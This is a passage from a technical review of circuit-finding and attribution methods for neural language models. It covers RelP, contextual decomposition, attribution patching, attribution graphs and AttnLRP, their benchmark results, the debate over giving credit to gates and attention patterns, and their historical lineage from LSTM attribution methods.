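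Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits of sparse-autoencoder features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They found the circuits using 300 examples and tested them on 100 others. RelP's circuits preserved about as much of the model's behaviour as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps. RelP did somewhat better on neuron circuits, and on feature circuits without the error terms for attention and MLPs. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

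### Benchmarks for finding circuits

CD-T, the transformer version of contextual decomposition, also did well at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. Hsu and colleagues report an average ROC AUC of 97% on the IOI, greater-than and documentation tasks. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen component of the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen component outside it, so guessing gives 50%. They credit much of CD-T's advantage to finding backup heads and heads that work against the right answer in the IOI circuit, both of which other methods struggle to find.

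Attributions can be compared with a hand-made circuit only where someone has already found one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, instead tests whether a circuit can do the task by itself. The test keeps the highest-scoring components or connections, replaces the activations of the rest with those from another prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. This is the circuit's faithfulness, which is 0 if none of the preference remains and 1 if the circuit matches the full model. In the original comparison, attribution methods and methods that use gradient descent to learn which components to keep did best.

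Arora and colleagues, who build graphs from neurons, added RelP to the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each score is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
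| The same, gradients averaged over blended inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| The same, gradients averaged over blended activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

On average, RelP only ties with plain edge attribution patching on the benchmark, and it has the sole best score on just one task, although it has been called the best attribution method there. RelP's closer agreement with activation patching did not produce clearly better circuits here. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the version with blended inputs did best on average across the whole benchmark.

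Good benchmark scores do not guarantee good results on a new task. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, tried edge attribution patching early on and found no reasonably faithful circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well in a competition based on the benchmark.

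By September 2026, a trained method called *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) led the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns one score for every connection. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, partly replaces the lower-scoring connections and adjusts the scores to preserve the right answer. The method is related to the ones it beat, because after one training step its scores are, on average, a form of integrated gradients.

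The leaderboard averages faithfulness over circuit sizes, and faithfulness can exceed 1. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full model did, presumably because they left out components that favour the wrong one. It does not mean that the circuits reproduce the model better. The influence patterns for BERT had the same problem. Arora and colleagues point out this flaw themselves, and also that large circuits dominate the average. They propose a second measure, which counts how often the circuit prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits.

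In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared their trained method with the published Matryoshka circuits on the benchmark's public test examples. Their method did better on the measure that penalises overshooting. Removing its circuits also reduced performance on the task more than removing the Matryoshka circuits did, even after subtracting the damage to other tasks.

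### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder predicted the same top token as their 18-layer model on only 50% of the test prompts. Adding constants for each prompt makes the match exact, but this does not show whether a graph describes the model's mechanism, so they also tested the graphs by intervention.

These tests compared how changing feature activations affected later layers in the original model and in the substitute model that the graph describes. The substitute's predictions were reasonable a few layers downstream but much worse further on. The substitute holds attention patterns, normalising factors and error terms fixed, while in the original all of these can respond to the change. The discrepancies probably accumulate from layer to layer. A long chain of edges is therefore weaker evidence than one edge between nearby layers.

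Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four kinds of subject-verb agreement to choose circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, then tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. Removing these neurons eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. The count of 200 is not directly comparable with the 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M, because the models differ and Arora and colleagues count neurons before the MLP's last matrix mixes them.

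They tested the edges separately. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores, they kept the strongest edges and removed any neuron left without an incoming or outgoing edge. About 100,000 edges were enough for a faithfulness of over 80%, but that is still far too many for a person to read, even if the circuit has few neurons. RelP restricted to direct effects did better than both integrated gradients and RelP that included effects through other neurons.

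For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they scaled the activations of each of the six groups of neurons they had labelled. Scaling five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, led the model to name the capital of another state. Scaling the group for the general idea of a state did not change the top answer, so its label or its importance in the graph is doubtful. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron that responds to text about state capitals made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

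### Whether patching is the right standard

Most of these comparisons treat the result of an intervention as the correct answer. One objection is that a patched run can combine activations that the model would never produce together on its own. The later layers then process input unlike anything they received in training, and their response may reveal little about how the model normally works. Arras, Osman and colleagues suspected the same problem when they removed numbers from the input of an LSTM that had learned to subtract.

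*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for studying circuits, warns that a circuit's faithfulness also depends on whether one replaces the rest of the model with zeros, averages or values from another prompt, and that this choice can reverse the ranking of methods. Zhang and colleagues, who use paraphrases to search for circuits, argue that different pairs of prompts for the same task can produce systematically different circuits.

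One reply is to take the replacement values from a real, closely matched prompt, as the benchmark does, or to repeat the test with several kinds of replacement. Arora and colleagues found that their main results on neurons held whether the replacement values were averages or zeros. Zhang and colleagues, who correct attribution patching with a few exact measurements, accept that a patching effect always depends on the chosen intervention and output measure. On this view, an attribution can still predict the effect of a particular patch correctly or incorrectly, but no single patch determines how important a component is in general.

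Backup components are a more serious problem, because they can hide a real cause even when the replacement is natural. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, the main heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over if the main heads are disabled. Patching the main heads therefore has little effect, although they do much of the copying in a normal run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups, the reverse of their importance in a normal run.

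Attributions may therefore sometimes disagree with patching without being wrong. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, which may be too small to activate the backup heads. A gradient-based attribution could then score a main head higher than patching does, and a comparison with patching would count this as an error even if the score described the head's normal role better.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues respond by holding some later components at their original values during the patch, so they cannot compensate. Averaged over many choices of which components to hold, the effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups. This reverses the misleading order but strengthens the first objection, because the model would not normally disable its main heads and leave the backups unchanged. Another option is to patch the main heads and their backups together. The number of possible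 sets doubles with each added component, so the researchers cannot test every set and train a ranking on a sample of them.

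## Whether gates and attention patterns should receive credit

Freezing a gate or an attention pattern shows what passed through it, but not why. Researchers who do this know about the omission but disagree about how much it matters and what to do about it.

### The case for freezing

Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention patterns because this makes everything between two features linear. They see this as splitting the work into two steps, first explaining the output given where the heads attend, then explaining why they attend there. Ali and colleagues froze the pattern to restore conservation. The success of signal-take-all in the LSTM tests also supports freezing the pattern.

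Linearity and conservation do not show that a gate contributes nothing. Freezing the signal instead and giving the gate all the credit would make the product just as linear, and the scores would sum to the same total. The choice of which factor to freeze must therefore be justified by the view that gates only control information, or by the LSTM experiments.

### Two prompts where the graph omits the choice

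Ameisen and colleagues provide the best evidence against their own method. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model chose "Sally" over other words that occurred earlier, such as "visiting" and "sad".

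The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues don't show how the model picked out "Sally". In small transformers, researchers had already explained this step with induction heads, which attend to a word because the word before it matches the current one. Here "Sally" follows "Aunt", and the text has just reached "Aunt" again. Since older methods could find this mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graphs might be a step backward in this case.

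Their other example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered B. The graph attributes this answer mainly to the token "B" and a feature active on the words after it, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers looked further and found three features active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features mattered. They could only guess how the features directed attention to option B.

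They report many more prompts for which freezing makes the graph essentially useless. They chose their paper's case studies partly because attention was not the crucial step in them, so those successes are little evidence of how often the problem occurs.

### What the arithmetic test could not show

Arras, Osman and colleagues avoided the same question in their LSTM experiments. They removed the markers that indicate which numbers to add, because it was unclear how much relevance a marker should receive.

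Suppose a model adds the marked numbers in a sequence, using a gate that opens only for marked numbers, and 0.9 is marked. Deleting either the number or its marker lowers the sum by 0.9. Signal-take-all gives 0.9 to the number and nothing to the marker, while the half rule gives 0.45 to each. Both rules conserve the total, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either.

In the version without markers, a number's position in its two-entry vector shows whether it counts, so each number is in effect its own marker. The researchers also summed the scores of both entries at each step, so credit for opening the gate and credit for the value could end up in the same total.

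Their subtraction task does involve control, because the arrival of the first number makes the LSTM subtract the next one. But for 0.9 and 0.6, the researchers defined the correct attributions as 0.9 and −0.6, which gives the first number no credit for reversing the sign of the second. This favours methods that ignore control. The test is good evidence that signal-take-all tracks the values an LSTM adds and subtracts, but it cannot show whether the inputs that control a gate deserve credit.

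Two other LSTM experiments, the moneybag task and Hao's letter pairs, did have a separate controlling input, and signal-take-all assigned that input no credit in either experiment.

### Credit for pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, keep the frozen pattern for tracing what a head copies and add a separate explanation of the pattern. A head's attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two vectors:

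$$s = r_q^\top W_{QK}\, r_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

Here $r_q$ is the residual stream at the position that attends (the query side) and $r_k$ is the stream at the position it might attend to (the key side). The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each vector while the other stays fixed. An SAE writes each vector as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. With activations $a_i$ and $a_j$ and feature vectors $d_i$ and $d_j$, multiplying out gives

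$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j \;+\; \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Each term belongs to one query feature and one key feature, and together the terms sum exactly to the score.

Contextual decomposition expands an LSTM's gate and signal into cross-terms in the same way, but it must then assign each cross-term to either the phrase or the remainder. Kamath and colleagues avoid this choice by crediting the pair.

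This preserves information that scores for single features lose. Given "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues traced this to two separate interactions. "Mary" on the query side matches a key feature for the word after "Mary", and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles matches itself. The mixed pairs contribute little. Suppose, for illustration, that each matching pair adds 3 to the attention score and each mixed pair adds 0. If all four pairs added 1.5 instead, the total would still be 6, and splitting each pair's contribution equally between its two features would still give each feature 1.5. The single-feature scores are the same in both cases, so only the pair scores show that the model uses two independent cues.

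Contextual decomposition carries its division through the sigmoid to the gate's actual value, whereas these pairs explain only the score that enters the softmax. An attention weight depends on how that score compares with the scores of other positions. A pair that adds 2 to every position's score does not change where the head attends, however large its contribution looks. Kamath and colleagues compute the pairs for all positions, including pairs with negative contributions, but people still have to find the important inhibitory pairs by hand.

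### The cost of explaining attention

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. If a hundred features are active at each of two positions, one head has 10,000 pairs for those positions alone.

One also needs to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to an edge, which they call its head loading. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in adjacent layers, the loading of head $h$ is

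$$a_s\, a_t\,\big(d_t^\top O_h V_h\, d_s\big)\, A_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $O_h V_h$ is the linear map that the head applies to what it copies and $A_h(p_s, p_t)$ is its attention weight between the two positions.

The formula requires adjacent layers because the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with distance. With ten heads per layer, there are about 26 billion ways to cross ten layers by taking one head or the residual connection at each, before counting intermediate positions. The researchers therefore place SAE features at every layer. But these features do not replace the MLPs as transcoders do, so attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear. Explaining the attention pattern this way therefore loses some of the linearity that justified freezing it.

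### What the pairs revealed

In the "Aunt Sally" example, one set of heads first copies information from "Aunt" to "Sally" by matching first names with the titles that precede them. When the text reaches "Aunt" again, other heads attend to "Sally" because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side of a selected 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

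They had to change so many heads partly because later heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. Weakening the "correct answer" features on option B, and adding them to A or C, supported this account. But error nodes hide most of the computation that produces those features, so the method explains why the heads attended to 1945 but not how the model identified it as correct.

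The clearest case for crediting attention patterns comes from asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", and if the question says "red", it answers "No". In both cases, features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, but different heads carry the information. One set of heads attends strongly when the colour and the object match, and another when they do not. Pairing yellow with banana raises the attention scores of the first set and lowers those of the second, and pairing red with banana does the opposite. The banana features also vary somewhat between the two questions, but not in a way that explains the different answers.

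Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. For these prompts, it is hard to maintain that a gate controls information but is not itself information, because the choice of head carries the answer.

These are selected case studies of one model, and they don't measure how often the method succeeds. They also leave out the effect of word position on attention, which should matter if a text mentions several aunts.

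### The dispute over AttnLRP

AttnLRP gives the attention pattern credit without using pairs. It splits the credit for each product equally between the two factors, then sends the pattern's share back through the softmax to individual queries and keys. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects to both steps.

One objection to the half rule is that the credit it assigns depends on the order of multiplication. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, if a network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6. The function is the same, so the rule violates implementation invariance. This is easy to fix in this example by treating the whole chain as one product and giving each factor 8. Signal-take-all also gives the same answer for both groupings,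 as long as the user always labels the same factor as the signal.

In ordinary attention the softmax separates the two products, so a programmer cannot regroup them. Linear attention has no softmax, so it allows either order. You and colleagues built two linear-attention networks with the same weights but different orders of multiplication, and trained them to recognise small images of handwritten digits. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing each pixel. Implementation invariance therefore does not guarantee that a method predicts the effects of removal.

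To examine the softmax step, they compared AttnLRP with the frozen-pattern rule in BERT models that classify film reviews. The table shows how closely each method's scores agree with leave-one-out, which masks one token at a time. It also reports a deletion test, which compares removing the least relevant tokens first with removing the most relevant first. Higher values in the table are better.

| Method | Leave-one-out, SST | Leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion, SST | Deletion, IMDB |
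|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Frozen pattern | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Freezing the attention pattern brings the attribution scores much closer to leave-one-out scores on SST but barely closer on IMDB, where the reviews are longer. In the deletion test, AttnLRP does better on one dataset and the frozen pattern does better on the other. Leave-one-out does worse than both methods on this test, by a wide margin on IMDB, so agreement with it is a doubtful measure of accuracy.

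You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. Freezing the attention pattern in only some layers helped most in the middle and late ones, while AttnLRP's rules could be more useful in early layers. However, freezing a layer's pattern both bypasses the softmax and gives the values all the credit for their product with the attention weights, instead of half, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

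One of their explanations also does not fit AttnLRP. They argue that relevance spreads evenly over the inputs when all attention scores are equal and the inputs are close to zero, but AttnLRP multiplies by the attention score, so a score of zero receives no relevance. Their other explanation, that the rule misallocates relevance when scores are large but similar, is more plausible. In the two-token example from earlier, adding 10 to both keys greatly changed AttnLRP's scores without changing the output.

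The frozen rule may do better on SST because AttnLRP distributes credit to attention patterns badly, not because the patterns deserve none. You et al. tested only BERT and toy networks, and they do not propose a better rule. The AttnLRP team does not seem to have published a reply. Others still use the AttnLRP rules. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses them to score tokens, for example, but this does not answer the objections.

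### Why halving fails in LSTMs but not in gated MLPs

The half rule was no better than chance on the film-review LSTM, yet AttnLRP, MambaLRP and RelP all use it for multiplicative gates. It probably did badly on the LSTM because the rule applies again at every time step. This is an inference that none of the papers that introduced or tested these rules makes, but the published results allow a rough check.

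In the arithmetic task, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that the memory cell accumulates the result. Suppose its forget gates stay close to 1 and none of the relevance given to gates returns to the numbers. A number $n$ that enters $k$ steps before the end then gets a score proportional to $n \cdot 2^{-k}$. At any fixed distance, the scores would match the numbers perfectly. But the distance varies between test sequences, which lowers the correlation. For addition, where the numbers average zero, it should be

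$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[2^{-k}]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[4^{-k}]}}$$

The test sequences had 13 or 14 steps, with the two relevant positions drawn at random. Assuming equal numbers of each length, the expected correlations can be calculated directly. Subtraction used only positive numbers, so its formula is slightly longer.

| Number | Expected from halving alone | Measured, half rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, first | 33% | 29.0% |
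| Addition, second | 62% | 51.5% |
| Subtraction, first | 7% | 7.7% |
| Subtraction, second | −15% | −28.9% |

The first three predictions are well within the spread among the 50 trained LSTMs, and the fourth is about two standard deviations off. Repeated halving is therefore enough to explain most of the half rule's failure on addition, but not all of it. Only 54% of the total score in that task, ignoring signs, fell on the two relevant numbers, so some relevance must have reached the distractors, probably through the gates.

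The coin-collecting LSTM provides another check on this explanation. Its forget gate is fixed at 1, so there is no product to halve along the memory, and the half rule should work. It did, detecting both the moneybag and the coins, but the evidence is a few example sequences, not a measured score.

In a gated MLP, both branches read the same input vector, so the two halves of the relevance are added back together there. Residual connections also let much of the relevance bypass the MLP, but the total would be preserved even without them.

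Residual connections matter more when AttnLRP halves the credit for products in attention, where the shares can go to different tokens. Each time a head moves information, the value at the source keeps only half of the credit. But information can move at most once per layer, and residual connections carry it unchanged through the other layers. The number of halvings therefore depends on how many times heads moved the information, not on how far back in the text it came from.

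A competing explanation is that the two kinds of gate do different things. An LSTM's sigmoid gate can only scale a signal, whereas both branches of a gated MLP can take large values and neither is clearly the signal. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues justify halving at Mamba's outer gate differently, on the grounds that it preserves the gradient's direction. The half rule scales both terms of the product's gradient equally, while freezing one factor removes a term.

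One could distinguish between the first two explanations by freezing an LSTM's forget gates and applying the half rule only at its input and output gates. If repeated halving causes the poor scores on the addition task, the scores should become almost perfect. If the cause is that sigmoid gates deserve no credit, the scores should stay poor. No one seems to have run this experiment.

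## Whether the transformer methods descend from the LSTM methods

The LSTM versions of relevance propagation, contextual decomposition and influence paths led to methods now used on transformers. Attribution patching and attribution graphs seem to have other origins. Freezing a forget gate and freezing an attention pattern are the same operation, but that similarity alone does not show that one method descends from another.

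The best evidence of descent is a citation that credits an LSTM paper with a specific step. Shared authors are also good evidence, because they must have known the earlier method. Matching formulas alone are weak evidence, since most of these formulas are short and follow from basic calculus.

A missing citation is weak evidence against descent, especially in this field. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of two groups of interpretability researchers, report that until mid-2023 most work on circuits appeared on blogs and forums, where authors cite less thoroughly than in journals. They note, for example, that a popular guide by Nanda credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had used it in 2020.

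### Relevance propagation

Transformer papers cite LSTM work for both of the main rules for products. Ali and colleagues cite the chapter by Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues for freezing the attention pattern. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite the same chapter, along with *MambaLRP*, for the half rule that RelP applies to gated MLPs. The chapter supports each rule for a different kind of LSTM, so transformer researchers could find precedents in it for two incompatible rules.

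The authors overlap too:

| Work | Montavon and Müller | Samek | Eberle | Rezaei Jafari | Nanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM papers, 2017 and 2019 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Frozen attention pattern, 2022 | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| AttnLRP, 2024 | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| MambaLRP, 2024 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| RelP, 2025 | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The LSTM papers and RelP have no authors in common, but every transformer or Mamba paper in the table shares an author with an earlier one. The papers are linked by both citations and shared authors, which makes this the clearest case of descent.

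However, not all of RelP comes from LSTM methods. Its normalisation rule has no LSTM precedent, and the tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models used neither of the two rules for products.

### Contextual decomposition and influence paths

CD-T descends from the LSTM methods. Hsu and colleagues state that it builds on the work of Murdoch, Singh, Jumelet and their colleagues. Bin Yu, the last author of the CD-T paper, also co-wrote the papers by Murdoch and by Singh. CD-T still divides every activation into $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and it takes its formula for splitting a bias from Singh and colleagues.

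CD-T also descends from circuit research, from which it takes its test tasks and its goal of finding a small subgraph. Hsu and colleagues compare choosing a starting decomposition to choosing what to replace an activation with in an intervention. They believe they were the first to use contextual decomposition for circuits, since earlier researchers had used it only to score inputs.

The line of descent has gaps. Jumelet and colleagues credited a phrase for signals that other words let through, an idea they borrowed from relevance propagation. Hsu and colleagues cite their paper, but CD-T does not use this idea in attention. Their related-work section on contextual decomposition also omits Jin and colleagues, who had already applied a version of the method to the transformer BERT in 2019.

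The BERT paper on influence patterns shares three authors with the LSTM paper on influence paths and clearly descends from it, but later transformer methods may not. Nanda and Syed and colleagues both describe ways to score connections inside a transformer, yet neither related-work section mentions influence paths.

### Attribution patching

Nanda describes attribution patching as an unfinished project from his time at Anthropic and gives much of the credit to Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume.

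He says that ROME, a 2022 paper on locating facts in GPT models, heavily inspired the work. The earliest example of activation patching he had seen was a 2020 study of gender bias by Vig and colleagues. They compared how a model continues "The nurse washed" and "The doctor washed", and swapped the activations of single components between the prompts to see which components carried the bias. They called this causal mediation analysis, a term from statistics. Kramár and colleagues trace the underlying ideas to Pearl in 2001 and to Robins and Greenland in 1992, five years before the LSTM.

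LSTM research is part of the history of such interventions, though not through attribution. Arora and colleagues list studies that intervene on a language model's internals, and the earliest is a 2018 paper by Giulianelli and colleagues on how an LSTM keeps track of a subject's grammatical number.

The gradient estimate has a separate history in pruning, where the aim is to make a network smaller by deleting the parts that matter least. Molchanov and colleagues (2017) estimated the effect on the loss $M$ of deleting an activation $a$ as

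$$\lvert M(0) - M(a)\rvert \approx \Big\lvert a\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\Big\rvert$$

The pruning estimate is the absolute value of attribution patching's estimate when the replacement activation is zero. Suppose an activation is 5 and its gradient is 0.8. Deleting the activation has an estimated effect of 0.8 × (0 − 5) = −4, so the pruning estimate is 4. Replacing it with a value of 3 from a second prompt has an estimated effect of 0.8 × (3 − 5) = −1.6. Michel, Levy and Neubig used the pruning estimate on the attention heads of transformers in 2019.

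Nanda's post includes a variant for attention patterns that needs no second prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which he describes as a linear approximation to setting the weight to zero. But his related-work section does not mention pruning, and he writes that he had not come across a gradient method designed to approximate patching.

The 2024 AtP\* paper, which Nanda later co-wrote with Kramár and colleagues, credits the estimate to Molchanov and colleagues, to a 2016 paper by Figurnov and colleagues, and to Nanda's own post. Syed and colleagues cite the method of Michel and colleagues as an existing heuristic for finding circuits. They also note that ACDC, the patching-based search they set out to beat, had already outperformed a pruning score for attention heads.

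Pruning researchers therefore had the formula first, but there is no sign that Nanda got it from them. The method's documented source is activation patching, and Nanda seems to have rediscovered the linear estimate independently.

Nanda's related-work section connects to LSTM attribution only through integrated gradients, his favourite gradient-based method. Its inventors tried it on an LSTM but designed it for deep networks in general. Syed and colleagues cite no attribution method for LSTMs in their main text.

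The mathematics is also evidence against descent from LSTM methods, because attribution patching uses the ordinary gradient and has no rule for dividing credit for a product. If Nanda had started from relevance propagation or contextual decomposition, his method would probably show some trace of their rules for products.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues say the core logic of their graphs is essentially the same as that of Dunefsky and colleagues, who introduced transcoders for tracing circuits. They credit *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) for frozen attention, and say its proposed extension to MLP layers is essentially the approach they use. Their related-work section also discusses sparse autoencoders, activation patching and attribution patching, but not attribution methods for LSTMs.

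None of the 27 authors wrote any of the LSTM papers on relevance propagation or contextual decomposition. Four of them, including Olah, co-wrote the 2021 framework. Nanda co-wrote both the framework and the transcoder paper, so shared authorship, the same test that links RelP to LSTMs, also links attribution graphs to earlier work on circuits.

The framework came out in 2021, before Ali and colleagues published their frozen-pattern rule for transformers in 2022, so the idea of freezing the pattern cannot have come from that paper. It could have come from the LSTM papers of 2017 and 2019, but the framework uses it differently. It freezes the pattern to study what a head copies, then separately analyses how the queries and keys produce the pattern, a step that signal-take-all lacks.

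The transformer methods may still descend from the LSTM methods, because someone at Anthropic could have read the attribution papers and absorbed the idea without citing it. The idea was in print and easy to recognise. In 2019, Jumelet and colleagues described relevance propagation in LSTMs as almost standard backpropagation, except that relevance does not pass into the gates. Ameisen and colleagues block the gradient at the attention pattern in the same way. Olah also knew LSTMs well, and Jumelet and colleagues based their diagram of an LSTM on one he had published in 2015.

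But someone can know how an LSTM works without knowing the attribution methods for it, and the history of the field makes independent discovery more likely. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, then the dominant but increasingly criticized way to explain image classifiers. Attribution for LSTMs grew partly out of saliency methods. Circuit researchers moved from images to language around 2021 without engaging with the people who already studied language models, many of whom had started with LSTMs. They later took up gradient-based attribution again, and Saphra and Wiegreffe give attribution patching as an example.

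Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the side that felt overlooked, but they thank both Olah and Nanda for discussions, so their account does not rely only on that side. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) also describes two separate communities and accusations that circuit researchers were rediscovering old methods, but it cites Saphra and Wiegreffe for this history and so adds little independent support.

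Independent discovery would not be surprising. Holding one factor of a product constant is the simplest way to make the product linear, and anyone who wants to trace contributions through a transformer has a reason to try it. The evidence therefore favours independent discovery for attribution graphs, though slightly less strongly than for attribution patching, because the graphs share a specific operation with the LSTM methods.

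### Where the lines met

The two lines of research began to merge in 2024, when Hsu and colleagues used contextual decomposition to find circuits. In 2025, RelP, which Nanda co-authored, combined relevance propagation with attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari ran its foundational experiments during MATS, a training programme that Saphra and Wiegreffe call a key entry point for people new to interpretability. The same year, several of the researchers behind AttnLRP used relevance propagation to prune language models and find circuits in them, which connected pruning research to the other two lines.

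Arora and colleagues then combined relevance propagation with attribution graphs. To explain the linear model in which they trace neurons, they cite Ali and colleagues, Ge and colleagues, and Ameisen and colleagues together, treating work from both lines as versions of one idea. Their attribution graphs use a rule from a chapter on LSTMs, but Ameisen and colleagues had already developed such graphs without it.

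Researchers now use RelP without revisiting the debate about gates. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses it on 400 examples to pick out candidate neurons, which are then tested by intervention. The final circuit in Pythia-1B has 18 neurons, all ranked in the top 35 by both RelP and integrated gradients. The two methods agreed on 44 of their top 50 neurons. Pythia models have no gated MLPs, so the half rule, RelP's most direct inheritance from LSTMs, did not apply.
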